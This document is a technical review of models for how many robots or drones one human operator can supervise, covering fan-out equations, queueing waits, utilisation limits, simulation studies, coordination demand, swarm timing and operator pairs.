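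A stronger test would take interaction effort from one set of races and use it to predict fan-out in another. The published figures allow a rough version of this. Interaction effort averaged 2.9 in the first test. In the maze with fewer obstacles, activity times were 4.99 for the simple robot, 11.36 for the bouncing robot and 24.18 for the planning robot. Dividing these times by 2.9 gives predicted fan-outs of 1.7, 3.9 and 8.3, compared with measured values of 1.84, 3.36 and 9.09. The errors are about 7%, 16% and 8%, which would be good enough for many design decisions. But a designer couldn't have made these predictions in advance, because the activity times come from the same races as the measured fan-outs.

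The simulated robots also never crashed or broke down. Olsen and Wood accepted that people would trust real robots less, but expected this to shorten activity times without affecting the equation. That may be right when the operator just checks on the robots more often, but it doesn't cover a robot that falls into a hole, which may take a very long time to rescue or never move again.

### Predicting a team's performance from single robots

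Crandall and colleagues used the secondary-task method to measure one robot's neglect and recovery curves, and predicted from them how well a multi-robot team would perform.

In their 2005 paper, the researchers first tested the measurements with 40 students and a simulated robot. Each student worked with the robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The computer locked them out for a random time of up to a minute and gave them arithmetic or a second robot to work on. By varying the length of the lockout, the researchers could see how far performance fell after each period of neglect and how long students took to restore it.

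The experiment compared three ways of controlling the robot. With a joystick, performance recovered fastest, but keeping average performance at about 30% took nearly constant attention. With point-to-point control, the student told the robot what to do at the next junction, and with scripted control, gave it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect, the robot was still performing at about 40% of its capacity under scripted control, but at or near zero under the other two.

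The lockout prevents operators from returning to a robot early and cutting the measurement of neglect time short. But it also hides the effect of distrust that Olsen and Wood found on their videotapes. Operators who are free to return early may do so, which leaves them less time for other robots than the curves suggest.

The method also takes a lot of data. The 40 students did 120 ten-minute sessions between them. According to Crandall's thesis, a few experiments can give an approximation, which would make the method more practical.

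The researchers then repeated the measurements with a real robot in a condemned building, using boxes as obstacles. Eight college students with some experience driving the robot took part, playing the video game Tetris as the distraction. Scripted control again tolerated neglect better, but point-to-point control now reached higher performance. The scripted robot did worse than in simulation largely because it could not determine its exact position, so it could go to the wrong place when given a point on the map. A designer who relied on the simulator might therefore have chosen the wrong control method. The experiment shows that the measurements can be made with a real robot, but the researchers did not predict how a team of real robots would perform.

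They tested their team predictions only in simulation. Thirteen people provided the curves for point-to-point control and for a more autonomous method, region-of-interest control, in which the operator marks a place on the map and the robot finds its own way there. They then predicted how well one person would do with three robots, assuming the operator made the best use of their time, for every mix of the two methods at three levels of maze difficulty.

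Crandall and colleagues (2003) converted predicted performance into a finishing time by dividing the distance a robot had to travel by its expected speed. The expected speed was the robot's top speed, 30 inches per second, multiplied by its predicted performance. For example, a robot with 3,000 inches to travel and a predicted performance of 50% should take 200 seconds.

A separate group of 24 people (23 in the 2003 account) then directed the three-robot teams until the robots had collected nine goals. Average finishing times were close to the predictions in most cases, especially in the easiest mazes. The teams also ranked from fastest to slowest almost as predicted, and those with more region-of-interest robots generally finished sooner. The researchers published the sizes of the errors only as a graph. Each average came from just 9 to 15 runs, so the close agreement may be partly due to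 chance.

In the harder mazes, people with two or three point-to-point robots finished much faster than predicted. Under the model, a third robot should have added nothing in these cases, because the operator would have no time for it. But the operators parked robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the others. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, so the robots weren't independent as the model requires.

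The model was therefore right that these operators had too much to do, but wrong about how they would respond. The test also covered only how fast a team of three would finish. In both this study and the races, no one calculated a maximum team size in advance and then added robots to check it.

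## Waiting time: queues and problems the operator has not noticed

Real robots don't keep to the perfect schedule that the fan-out equation assumes. Sometimes none of them needs the operator, who can't use the idle time to handle later calls. At other times, three call at once and two have to wait.

### When calls collide

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate these waits. The hypothetical robot's neglect time (NT) of 60 seconds and interaction time (IT) of 15 seconds are now averages of random times. The simplest assumption is that the times follow an exponential distribution, so a running robot is as likely to need the operator in the next second whether it has just started or has been running for five minutes. More than a fifth of its runs then end within 15 seconds, and about one in seven lasts longer than two minutes.

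One operator looks after N of these robots and helps one at a time. Engineers use the same model for a mechanic who looks after a row of machines. Let r stand for IT/NT, which is 0.25 here, and let k be the number of robots that need the operator, including the one receiving help. Only the other N − k robots can still call. In the long run, k must rise from one value to the next as often as it falls back, which gives:

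share of time with k + 1 robots in need = (N − k) × r × share of time with k in need

For five robots, give the state with no robot in need a weight of 1. The rule then gives weights of 1.25, 1.25, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.12 for one to five robots in need. The weights add up to 5.02, so no robot needs the operator for 1/5.02 of the time, or 20%. The operator is busy for the other 80%. The sum of the weights, S(N), can also be built up one robot at a time:

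S(0) = 1

S(N) = 1 + N × r × S(N − 1)

utilisation = 1 − 1/S(N)

The mean wait follows from the length of a robot's cycle. Each robot runs, waits and gets help, which takes NT + wait + IT on average. During that time the operator does one interaction per robot, or N × IT seconds of work. Utilisation is therefore N × IT divided by the length of the cycle, and rearranging gives:

mean wait = N × IT / utilisation − NT − IT

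The table shows the results for the hypothetical robot, assuming that it does no work while it waits or gets help.

| Robots | Utilisation | Mean wait | Robots running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 s | 0.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 3 s | 1.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 7 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 27 s | 3.5 |

The original equation gives this robot a fan-out of five, with the operator always busy, no robot ever waiting and four running at any moment. If calls come at random times, the operator of five robots is idle a fifth of the time, yet the mean wait is 19 seconds. The operator is free to take about 31% of calls immediately, and the rest wait 27 seconds on average. An average of only 3.2 robots are running, the same as with four robots on a perfect schedule.

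Any team of two or more robots will have some waiting, so a designer has to decide how much is acceptable, just as the original equation required someone to choose a performance threshold.

These waits also depend on how irregular the times are. If every interaction took exactly 15 seconds and only the calls were random, the mean wait with five robots would be about 14 seconds instead of 19. Calls that come in bunches make the wait longer. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson) describes a NASA simulation of food deliveries in which each pilot supervised 12 drones, and a single temporary no-fly zone forced the pilot to reroute two or four of them at once. Enemy action can also bunch calls. The formula assumes that robots call independently of one another, so it underestimates waiting in these cases.

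### The 70 percent limit

Cummings and Mitchell state that people perform significantly worse when they are busy for more than 70% of the time. They cite three earlier studies, including Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 work on operator capacity. Under this rule, the operator in the table could supervise four robots but not five.

The mean wait grows with each added robot, with no sudden change at 70% utilisation, so any limit there would have to come from people making more mistakes or noticing less when they are that busy. Utilisation also doesn't account for how long a robot can wait before the delay matters. If NT and IT were both ten times as long, four robots would still keep the operator busy 69% of the time, but the mean wait would be two minutes.

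Nehme's 2009 thesis, *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, gives some evidence on this from an experiment in which 74 people each supervised five simulated vehicles online for ten minutes. One group had five identical aircraft, and the other two had different mixes of aircraft and slower underwater vehicles. The vehicles travelled by themselves to places of interest, where the person searched the camera picture for something like a car or a swimming pool. Sometimes a threat area appeared across a vehicle's path. Nehme compared how long people took to respond with how busy they were during the same two-and-a-half-minute period.

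People with five identical aircraft responded more slowly when they were 70% to 90% busy than when they were 60% to 70% busy. That fits the limit, although the overall test for this group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). In the group with three aircraft and two underwater vehicles, delays were longer at 80% to 90% than anywhere between 40% and 70%, but they were also longer at 30% to 40%. In the most mixed group, people were already slower at 60% to 70% than at 30% to 40%. Very busy people seem to respond later, but the utilisation at which delays start to grow varies between tasks.

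It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from being busy. Nehme did not assign people to different levels of utilisation, so someone who works slowly could be both busier and later to respond. Some of the extra delay may also be ordinary queueing, because a camera search took about 25 seconds and a busy person was more likely to be in the middle of one when a threat appeared. Nehme used threats because avoiding them was the highest priority, but people may still have finished a search before responding to a threat.

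Researchers also measure utilisation in different ways. Nehme counted only the time people spent operating the display and left out monitoring, while interaction time in the queue model includes thinking. An operator who is 70% busy by Nehme's measure could be much busier by the queue model's. The 70% figure is useful as a warning that a team may be too large, but the evidence is too weak to make it a firm limit.

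### Adding waiting to the fan-out equation

Cummings and Mitchell revised the equation to include waiting time (WT):

FO = 1 + NT / (IT + WT)

If the hypothetical robot waits 15 seconds before each interaction, its fan-out drops from five to three, because each 60 seconds of neglect is now accompanied by 30 seconds of waiting and interaction instead of 15 seconds of interaction alone.

Waiting time has two parts. A robot may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another robot, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. The second kind of wait comes from a loss of situation awareness, which can happen when the operator is overloaded or bored. This wait can last from seconds to minutes.

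Cummings and Mitchell also define interaction wait time, the delay within an interaction before the drone's performance recovers. They count it as part of IT so that it doesn't enter the equation twice. They could not measure the switching delay within it separately, because mouse clicks show when a person selects a drone but not when the person understands its problem.

Chandarana and colleagues later found that the time pilots took to send a first new route helped predict the workload they reported. They took this as support for Cummings and Mitchell's view that reorientation matters. But that time also includes planning the route and speaking the command to a researcher who entered it. The analysis also used only ten pilots.

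The revised equation is hard to apply partly because Cummings and Mitchell define WT as the sum of all waits, while NT and IT describe a single cycle. Anyone using the equation has to convert that sum into a wait per interaction.

It also counts queueing twice. While robot B waits, the operator is helping robot A, and A's interaction time already includes those seconds. Adding B's wait to B's interaction time counts the same seconds again as a demand on the operator. This objection doesn't apply when the operator is idle and has missed a problem, because that time is lost.

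Cummings and Mitchell present the revised figure as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction. But if the calculation counts some time twice, the figure may be lower than the number of robots an operator can manage, in which case it isn't an upper limit. Nehme considers it good only for "ballpark" predictions.

### Twelve people and four drones

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed drones on a mission against air defences. Most were officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions.

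The drones started with planned routes and targets, and had to strike each target within a set time. The operator had to change the plans when, for example, a new target appeared, a threat area moved or a drone developed a fault. The easier session had seven such events and the harder one 13. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) add that the harder session sometimes had two or three events within 60 seconds.

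Each person used one of four versions of the display:

- The manual version listed the schedule in a table, and the operator had to arm and fire the weapons.
- The passive version showed the same information as a coloured timeline for each drone.
- The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended delaying a strike to spread out the work.
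- The super-active version used management by exception for arming and firing, and gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each action.

The average delay was 81.5 seconds during interactions, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds from problems the operator hadn't noticed. These appear to be totals for a whole session, since Mitchell and colleagues added up each drone's waits. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typical cases were a drone left circling because the operator had forgotten to fire, and a drone that flew into a threat area without the operator trying to redirect it.

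The split between these kinds of delay is less certain than it appears from the figures. The researchers reconstructed each session from computer logs, screenshots and an observer's notes. They classed a problem as unnoticed if the operator was inactive while a drone needed help, but an inactive person may be thinking, as Olsen and Wood had found when they tried to measure interaction time. The researchers also assigned some waiting times instead of measuring them, using 30 seconds when a drone missed a target and 45 seconds when it missed a required damage check.

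Cummings and Mitchell then used both the original equation and their revision to predict capacity in the harder session. Including the waits cut the prediction by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. An original fan-out of five drones would fall to 3.2 with the smallest cut and 1.7 with the largest.

Management by exception had the smallest fall, 36%. The computer handled arming and firing, but operators still had to notice when a route or target needed changing. Mitchell and colleagues report that this version had the best results on several measures, but its drones destroyed friendly targets more often. The scoring treated the time a drone spent attacking a cancelled target as waiting, so the equation gives such an attack no more weight than a detour of the same length.

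### Why advice about the schedule made waiting worse

The active version was meant to prevent queues by warning operators about upcoming busy periods. But it produced the most waiting in the harder session, and its operators spent as long in queues as those with the manual table.

Each recommendation dealt with only one conflict. Delaying a strike removed that conflict but sometimes created another later in the schedule, which led to a new warning. The operator also had to ask for permission to delay a strike, and wait five seconds for the answer before making another request. The chance of approval was close to 100% for requests made 15 minutes ahead and fell to zero as the deadline arrived.

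Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that operators became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. The display didn't show how likely a request was to succeed, and operators tended to treat all requests as equally promising. While they worked on conflicts that might never matter, they missed drones that needed immediate help. Several difficult changes of plan then arrived late in the session, and long queues formed.

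The recommendations added a task that the operator could work on indefinitely. A designer who counted only the interactions the drones required would have missed this task and overestimated fan-out.

### A wait measured with four drones

Only three people used each display, so one unusual person could change an average a lot. The unnoticed waits also varied widely, with a mean of 264 seconds and a standard deviation of 240. Display type had a clear statistical effect only on delays inside interactions. For unnoticed problems, the overall difference between displays was not significant, although the active version did worse than management by exception in the harder session. The experiment gives good reason to think that unnoticed problems can matter more than queues, but the 36% and 67% figures are rough.

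The calculation also uses waits measured with four drones to predict how many drones a person could control. Waiting depends on team size, so the prediction depends on the size of the team the researchers tested. The table below shows how large this effect is for the hypothetical robot, using the queue model's waits in the revised equation and assuming that the operator notices every call at once.

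| Robots in the test | Mean wait | Revised fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 s | 4.3 |
| 3 | 7 s | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12 s | 3.2 |
| 5 | 19 s | 2.8 |
| 6 | 27 s | 2.4 |

The robots and the operator are the same in every row, but a test with two robots suggests that one person can manage four, while a test with six suggests two. A consistent estimate must use the waiting time for the team size being considered. By that test, one person can manage three robots, because the revised fan-out with three is 3.7, but not four, because with four it is only 3.2. Finding this limit requires knowing the waiting time at each team size.

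Cummings and Mitchell did not test other team sizes. They point out that operators with the active display struggled with four drones and also had the lowest predicted capacity. This is weak support, because the long waits that showed they were struggling also lowered the prediction.

### Simulating one event at a time

Discrete-event simulation can estimate the waits for any team size without a new experiment for each. The computer keeps a clock and a list of coming events, and jumps from one event to the next. It draws a random running time for each vehicle. When that time ends, the vehicle joins the operator's queue. The simulated operator picks the next vehicle according to a rule, spends a random interaction time on it and sends it off again. After thousands of simulated missions, the computer can calculate average waits, utilisation and the number of tasks completed.

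With identical robots and exponentially distributed times, this model would give the same results as the queue formula. Unlike the formula, it also allows the times to follow any pattern, the robots to differ, and urgent calls to go first. Nehme built such a model to study mixed teams.

His model separates calls that depend on the operator's last answer from those that don't. A drone waiting for someone to check a picture doesn't send another, so a slow operator gets fewer requests. But a new threat area can appear however many problems are already waiting, so calls of this kind can pile up without limit. In the queue formula, there are never more calls than robots.

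The model also adds a delay for problems the operator hasn't noticed. Nehme made this delay depend on utilisation, so it is shortest when the operator is moderately busy and longer when the operator is overloaded or has very little to do. If a team gets larger, the simulated operator becomes busier, notices problems later and completes fewer tasks than queueing alone would predict. The model therefore calculates waiting time for each team instead of carrying it over from a test with four drones.

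Nehme compared the model's predictions with results from the 74 people who had supervised five vehicles. The model reproduced the average waits, utilisation and scores of all three groups, but he had taken its interaction and running times from those same people. He then tried a harder test, predicting the other two groups' results from the data of the group with three aircraft and two underwater vehicles. The predictions were close for five identical aircraft. For the most mixed team, the model underestimated the operator's workload and overestimated the score. People in that group had more time and spent 27.6 seconds on each camera search, compared with 24.4 seconds in the group that supplied the data. The predicted wait was accurate only because underestimating the search time offset another error, in predicting which tasks people would do first.

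In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) report that including the measured link between utilisation and delay made the simulation more accurate, both for the original data and for other teams.

Nehme also tried the model on an earlier maze experiment in which people directed two, four, six or eight robots. The model captured how performance and utilisation changed with team size, but it was less accurate for two robots, apparently because it overestimated how long an operator with little to do takes to notice problems. When the model left out the delay in noticing problems, it predicted too high a score for teams of four or more. However, Nehme had adjusted that delay to fit these results, so some of the improvement from including it was inevitable.

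The most useful evidence comes from testing changes based on the model. Nehme used it to look for changes that would shorten waits, and it predicted that average waits could fall by 30%. He then made some of these changes to the test system, and a further experiment confirmed their predicted benefit. This supports using the simulation to compare designs, but it is weaker evidence for a maximum team size. In one run, the simulated operator became almost fully busy at about nine vehicles, but the people in that experiment had supervised only five.

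A simulation also needs accurate measurements. Nehme found that errors in interaction time affected the predicted waits more than errors in how often calls arrived. The queue formula is more sensitive to interaction time too. With five of the hypothetical robots, making interactions 20% longer raises the mean wait from 19 to 27 seconds, while making neglect times 20% longer lowers it only to 16 seconds.

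Predictions of unusually long waits are less reliable than predictions of the average wait. Waits varied less in Nehme's simulation than in the experiment because every simulated operator chose tasks by the same rule and took the same average time to notice a problem at a given level of utilisation, while real operators differ in both. If a drone can safely circle for 30 seconds but not for two minutes, the simulation could predict the mean wait correctly and still underestimate how often the drone would wait too long.

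## Extensions for mission performance, imperfect attention and cooperating robots

While a search drone waits two minutes for its operator, it may only use some fuel, or a target may escape. The fan-out equation gives the same result in both cases because it has no term for mission performance. It also assumes that the operator divides attention perfectly and that the robots work independently. Researchers have tried to relax each of these assumptions.

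### The best number of drones

The equation gives the largest team that one operator can keep above a threshold, but a smaller team may do the job better. To find the best size, Cummings, Nehme and Crandall (2007) developed a cost model in *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*. The model adds up fuel and other running costs, the cost of missed targets, and the cost of delays that the operator causes. A team with too few drones misses targets because it can't reach them all in time. Each added drone raises the running costs and gives the operator more to do, so at some point the extra delays outweigh the benefit of reaching more targets.

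The researchers combined experiments on simulated armed drones with simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes to a solution and accepts fewer harmful ones as it goes on. They compared a perfect operator with a more realistic one, who loses time to poor decisions, communication problems and mental overload. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that the best team had two to four drones and that the model predicted a marked decline in performance beyond about five. The review also gives five as the most drones an operator could control in this work, so the best team was smaller than the largest manageable one.

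The best team size depends on the costs. In an invented example, drones have the NT of 60 seconds and IT of 15 seconds used in the queue calculation. Each drone does work worth 100 an hour while running and costs a fixed amount per hour whether running or waiting. The table shows the value of the team's work minus its cost.

| Drones | Running on average | Net value at a cost of 30 each | At 50 each | At 70 each |
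|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 94 | 54 | 14 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 156 | 76 | −4 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 170 | 70 | −30 |
| 6 | 3.53 | 173 | 53 | −67 |
| 7 | 3.75 | 165 | 25 | −115 |

The best team has six drones at the low cost, four at the middle cost and two at the high cost. The basic equation gives five at all three costs. At the middle cost, one drone too many or too few reduces net value by only about 8%, so a rough estimate of the best size may be good enough.

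The published optimum of two to four therefore applies to one kind of mission with one set of costs. It would probably be higher for drones that cost little to leave waiting. Someone also has to decide how much fuel a missed target is worth, and that choice can change the optimum.

In a 2026 experiment, Xu and colleagues judged team size by the operator's situation awareness instead of by cost. They had calculated a fan-out of about 10.6, and they asked six professional pilots to supervise fleets of up to 15 simulated inspection drones. They measured awareness with a standard test, interrupting the task to ask the pilots what they knew. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones without losing awareness. With more, their mental load increased and they began to deal with problems only as they came up.

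The calculated figure is close to the top of that range, which is encouraging, but six pilots are too few to determine a limit precisely. A late response also did less harm than it might on an attack mission, because while a pilot was flying one drone by hand, the other drones could resolve route conflicts, return home or hold position by themselves.

### Measuring attention as well as time

The basic equation uses only two times, so it leaves out a lot about performance. Suppose two robots both have an NT of 60 seconds. One robot's performance falls at a steady rate from 100% to 40% over that minute, while the other's stays at 100% for 50 seconds and then falls at a steady rate to 40% in the last ten. The first averages 70% while the operator is away and the second averages 95%, but the equation doesn't distinguish between them.

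Crandall and Cummings therefore proposed measuring performance as well as time. If P(t) is a robot's expected performance after t seconds of neglect, then:

average performance while neglected = (1 / NT) × ∫ P(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = NT

A similar average over IT gives the robot's performance while the operator is helping it. They grouped these and other measures into three classes:

- Interaction efficiency describes how long an interaction takes and how much the robot's performance benefits from it.
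- Neglect efficiency describes how long and how well the robot works while the operator is away.
- Attention allocation efficiency describes how well the operator divides time between robots. Measures include the time taken to choose the next robot, how often that choice is the right one, and the delay from problems the operator hasn't noticed.

The basic equation has nothing from the last class, because it assumes perfect scheduling.

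To test whether the three classes could predict a team's performance, Crandall and Cummings had 12 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Each person did six eight-minute sessions, one with each team size and then two repeats. The robots had to find objects in an unmapped maze and carry them out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for examining a camera picture. Robots still in the maze when the session ended were lost, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

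Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they went deeper into the maze to get them, and they lost more robots than smaller teams. Overall, the best team size was between four and six robots.

IT hardly changed with team size, but NT rose sharply. IT was about 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, whereas Olsen and Goodrich had expected interactions to take more effort in larger teams. Operators with two robots had spare time and often changed their routes before the robots reached their goals. Operators with eight left them alone for longer and also sent them to more distant goals. The same robots therefore had very different neglect times depending on how busy the operator was.

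Crandall and Cummings estimated that people also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew. They simulated different ways of choosing and compared people's choices with the best ones from the simulations.

### Predicting other team sizes

A designer would like to test a small team and predict how a larger one will do. Crandall and Cummings tried this with four published methods, using the data from each team size in turn to predict the best size.

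| Method | Predicted best size |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rises with the size of the team tested; about 4 from the eight-robot data |
| 1 + NT/IT | Rises with the size of the team tested; between 4 and 6 from the six- and eight-robot data |
| Revised equation with waiting time | Fairly steady, but too low |
| Predicted team performance from the 2005 model | 3 from the two-, four- and eight-robot data; 5 from the six-robot data |

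None of them consistently gave the observed four to six. The first two methods worked only when the test team was about as large as the best team or larger, so they could not predict the best size from tests with smaller teams.

It is surprising that the revised equation's answer stayed steady in the experiment, because in the queue calculation, which kept NT fixed, it fell as the test team grew. In the experiment, NT increased along with the waits, and the two effects largely cancelled out. This may not happen in another task. For example, if a drone always needs help after ten minutes, giving the operator more drones won't lengthen its neglect time.

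Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation that used measures from all three classes, including how people chose the next robot and how long they took to choose. They ran it 10,000 times for each prediction. Its predictions followed the observed trends and were reasonably accurate for the team size that had supplied the data, though they tended to be slightly too low for objects collected and too high for robots lost. They were less accurate for team sizes further from the one tested, especially when the simulation used data from two-robot teams to predict the results of larger teams.

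The simulation assumed that people and robots would behave the same way in a team of any size, and the experiment had already shown that they don't. Crandall and Cummings suggested testing several team sizes to learn how the measures change, but this requires a larger study.

### Telling the operator where to look

If operators choose the wrong robot more often in larger teams, software could choose for them. This should help if operators can switch to the robot it picks without losing efficiency. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, using two experiments on a simulated search for disaster victims. The robots followed planned paths but sometimes failed, and the operator had to get them going again while watching their camera feeds for victims and marking them on a map.

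In one experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots under three conditions: no alarms, all alarms shown at once, and one alarm shown at a time in order of arrival. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered, and people who saw one alarm at a time should have done as well as people who saw the full list.

Operators given single alarms were slower to attend to a robot when a victim came into view than those given the full list, with a total delay of 1,548 seconds compared with 1,303. The delay without alarms was 1,559 seconds, so single alarms barely reduced it. However, the number of victims found did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

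The other experiment used eight robots and failures that took different lengths of time to fix. Thirty people saw either the full list of alarms, one alarm at a time in order of arrival, or one alarm at a time with the quickest repair first. In queueing theory, doing the shortest job first completes the most jobs in a given time, so quickest-first should have worked best.

| | Full list | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
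|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |

People fixed failures no better under the theoretically best rule than when they chose robots themselves. Lewis and colleagues suggest that being directed to a robot may make it harder to switch tasks, or that people resisted instructions that conflicted with their own plans. A person who picks a robot from a full list has also learned something about the others.

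With single alarms, people missed fewer victims and were less frustrated, perhaps because they spent less effort checking for failures and choosing between them. But as in the first experiment, the number of victims found did not differ significantly. Fixing the quickest problems first can also leave a robot with a difficult problem waiting a long time, which matters if that robot is in danger.

Another way to help the operator is to change when the robots request help. *Reverse to Advance*, the 2026 paper on ten robots sharing an operator, proposes staggering the robots' work so that fewer alerts coincide, and pausing only the robots that are waiting for help. This does not change the operator's choices, but the researchers did not test it with a team.

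### When robots depend on one another

In all these experiments, each robot could continue its task regardless of what the others did. Crandall and Cummings (2007) suggested in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that links between robots might need their own class of metrics, but they did not develop one.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh extended the neglect tolerance model to cover such links. They divided each robot's neglect time into occupied time (OT), which the operator spends on other robots to keep them coordinated with this one, and free time (FT). Coordination demand (CD) is the occupied share:

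CD = OT / NT = 1 − FT / NT

A coordination demand of 0 means that all of the neglect time is free, and 1 means that none of it is. Only the free time is available for robots outside the cooperating group. If these robots have the same IT, the number that the operator can also serve is:

robots outside the group = (1 − CD) × NT / IT

Suppose two of the hypothetical robots work as a pair, again with an NT of 60 seconds and an IT of 15. If the operator spends 30 seconds of robot A's neglect time on robot B to coordinate the pair, CD is 0.5. The remaining 30 seconds are enough for two other robots, so the operator can manage four robots instead of five. If robot B needed only its usual 15 seconds, CD would be 0.25 and the operator could still manage five. Coordination reduces fan-out only when it takes more of the operator's time than the robots would need separately.

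The researchers tested the measure on a task in which two simulated robots had to push a box down a hallway together. The 14 participants also had a matching task to do whenever they weren't busy with the robots. When they steered the robots by hand, they had to switch constantly between them and nobody did any matching, so CD was 1. When they could give each robot a series of points to drive to, they had some free time. Two identical robots took less attention than a mismatched pair, whose uneven pushing needed more correction.

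In the second experiment, 19 people searched a damaged building with six robots. Three "explorers" built the map and three "inspectors" carried cameras. A person could mark a victim only in an area that an explorer had already mapped, so the two types had to stay reasonably close together. The explorers had a sensor range of 20 metres in one condition and 5 metres in another. In a third condition, the range was also 5 metres, but each explorer automatically followed an inspector.

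Automatic following greatly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand. People also found more victims than when they coordinated the short-range robots themselves, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). With the longer range, people searched more of the building and found more victims than with the shorter one, even though the explorers' coordination demand was higher. The researchers had expected lower demand to go with more victims found, but they did not find this relationship.

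A low value is also ambiguous, since it may mean either that the robots coordinate well by themselves or that the operator has forgotten some of them. One operator had values of only 0.185 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors because they ignored some robots while attending to others. The measure can help explain where an operator's time went, but a separate measure is needed to tell whether the team did its job.

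### How workload grows with the size of the group

Each independent robot adds the same amount of work for the operator, so ten robots need twice as much attention as five. If the operator has to coordinate the robots, work can grow faster than the team because each new robot may have to be coordinated with all the others. A team of five has ten possible pairs, and a team of ten has 45. But if one command directs the whole group, adding robots may not add any work.

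The table compares these cases with invented figures. Each independent robot needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75-second cycle. In the coordinated team, the operator also spends three seconds per cycle on each pair of robots. In the last column, one 15-second command per cycle directs all the robots.

| Robots | Independent | Coordinated by the operator | One group command |
|---|---|---|---|
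| 2 | 30 s | 33 s | 15 s |
| 3 | 45 s | 54 s | 15 s |
| 4 | 60 s | 78 s | 15 s |
| 5 | 75 s | 105 s | 15 s |
| 10 | 150 s | 285 s | 15 s |

The operator can manage five independent robots but only three coordinated ones, and commands alone do not limit the size of the group. Real teams may not need coordination between every pair of robots. In the building search with automatic following, the operator could direct three pairs while software coordinates the robots within each pair.

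*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* describes a 2022 system for commanding a whole group of rovers. The operator gestures on a touchscreen to show how the rovers should spread out over an area. Software on each rover works out that rover's movements, so the operator doesn't have to direct each one. The operator follows progress on a map and plots, or by watching the rovers directly, and decides when to send the next command.

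The operator's workload stays flat only if no robot needs individual help. Suppose each robot in a swarm of 100 gets stuck once an hour and takes 15 seconds to rescue. The rescues alone take 25 minutes of every hour, or 42% of the operator's time, and with 240 robots they would take all of it. To keep the workload flat, the swarm must be able to abandon stuck robots or rescue them itself.

A larger swarm may also affect the operator in ways that a count of commands doesn't capture. *From One to Many* (2024) describes earlier findings that people felt more aroused when watching more robots. When people controlled the swarm, more robots and faster movement made them feel more absorbed and changed their sense of time. These effects aren't measures of workload, but an altered sense of time could affect the operator's judgment of how long to wait before giving another command.

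### When a swarm needs to be left alone

In the models so far, a robot's performance can only stay level or fall while the operator is away, but a swarm's performance can improve. Each robot follows simple rules based on what nearby robots are doing, and a new command takes time to spread through the group. If the operator sends another command too soon, the robots may still be scattered or heading in different directions, and they then take longer to get organised.

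Researchers use the term neglect benevolence for cases where a swarm benefits from being neglected for a while. As an invented example, suppose the mission changes while a swarm is moving into formation. If the operator redirects the swarm at once, it may need 90 seconds to reach the new goal. If the operator first gives it 30 seconds to settle, it may need only 50 more, so it arrives 10 seconds sooner despite the later command.

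Neglect time sets only an upper limit on how long an operator should leave a robot alone, but a swarm with neglect benevolence also has a minimum. This could help an operator with several swarms, who can deal with the others while one settles. In the maze experiment, however, people with two robots had spare time and liked to step in early. An operator who did the same with such a swarm could do harm.

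Operators need to know when the swarm is ready for a new command. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people redirect a swarm from one shape to another and found that they could learn to come close to the best possible timing. People did better when the display showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on, since these indicate how far the swarm has settled. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests that software could estimate readiness from the time since the last command, how closely the robots are keeping together and how accurately they are following the intended direction.

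Waiting for the best moment makes sense only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. If the swarm is flying towards a newly discovered threat, an immediate but inefficient change of course may be better than a more efficient one that comes too late.

### Sharing the robots between operators

When one person has too many robots, another option is to add a second person. Whetten and colleagues compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated bomb search. Some had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. Others had these six plus eight that cleared mines outdoors. Either member of a pair could command any robot, and if their orders conflicted, the robot followed the latest one.

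Fan-out per person was more than 35% lower when people worked in pairs. With the six bomb-search robots, a person working alone kept an average of 3.47 active, while each member of a pair kept 2.19 active, or 4.38 per pair. The second person therefore increased the number of active robots by only about a quarter. In the larger task, a pair found about 30 mines, compared with 28 for one person.

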